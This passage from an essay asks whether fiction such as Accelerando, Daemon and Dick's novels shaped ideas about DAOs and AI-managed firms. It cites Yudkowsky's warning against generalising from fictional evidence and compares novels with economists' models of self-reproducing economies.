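Stross complained in 2023 that rich technology enthusiasts had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Willison quotes the remark in *Did you ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living*, along with Stross's reminder that science fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists.

DAOs look like a good test of this charge. Macx's network in *Accelerando* consists of companies that run on code. In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer leaves behind a program that starts up when it detects the news of his death, recruits people and takes over businesses. Bayern's founder who walks away from her company is much like him, except that she stays within the law. But the reading list in Ethereum's white paper, which presents DAOs as one use of the new blockchain, consists of technical papers,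 talks and articles by programmers, including one on "decentralized autonomous corporations" from *Bitcoin Magazine*, and includes no novels. Some of those programmers may well have read Stross or Suarez, but the documented sources for the DAO are the work of other engineers.

Lawyers borrow from fiction more openly. Rhee's title, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, comes from Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*. Rhee calls great science fiction "prescient" and writes that Dick "even got the year almost right". Dick set the first edition in 1992, but later editions moved the story to 2021. Rhee's proposal to allow AI managers in some firms but not others would be just as strong without the novel.

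### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky described the underlying mistake in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. People who discuss the future of AI often bring up a film as if it were a historical case. But a writer chose the film's events, usually for their drama, so they aren't evidence of how likely such events are. He added that a film can distort a discussion even when everyone agrees it is unrealistic, because people start from its plot and adjust from there instead of starting from what they know.

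Adding uncertain events to a story makes it less likely, even if a reader finds every step believable. If a plot needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Critch partly avoids this problem by telling his production web story several times with different details, so that his conclusion does not depend on whether management or engineering is automated first, though he chose the ending every time.

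The steel and robot firms are also fictional, but they are more useful as evidence than Stross's Economics 2.0 because a reader can change the numbers and see whether the loop still grows. Binder and Vienneau could replace the invented figures with real ones. A reader has no similar way to test Stross's claim that the new economy is "superior", or to find out how much ore Dick's factories had left.

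Economists imagined an economy without consumers well before novelists did. Tugan-Baranovsky described machines turning coal and iron into more coal and iron about fifty years before Pohl wrote about ration stamps. Few people outside the history of economics remember his example, while Bostrom's empty Disneyland needs no explanation. The LessWrong readers who asked who that planet's companies were selling to restarted, apparently without knowing it, an argument that Luxemburg and Bukharin had a century earlier.
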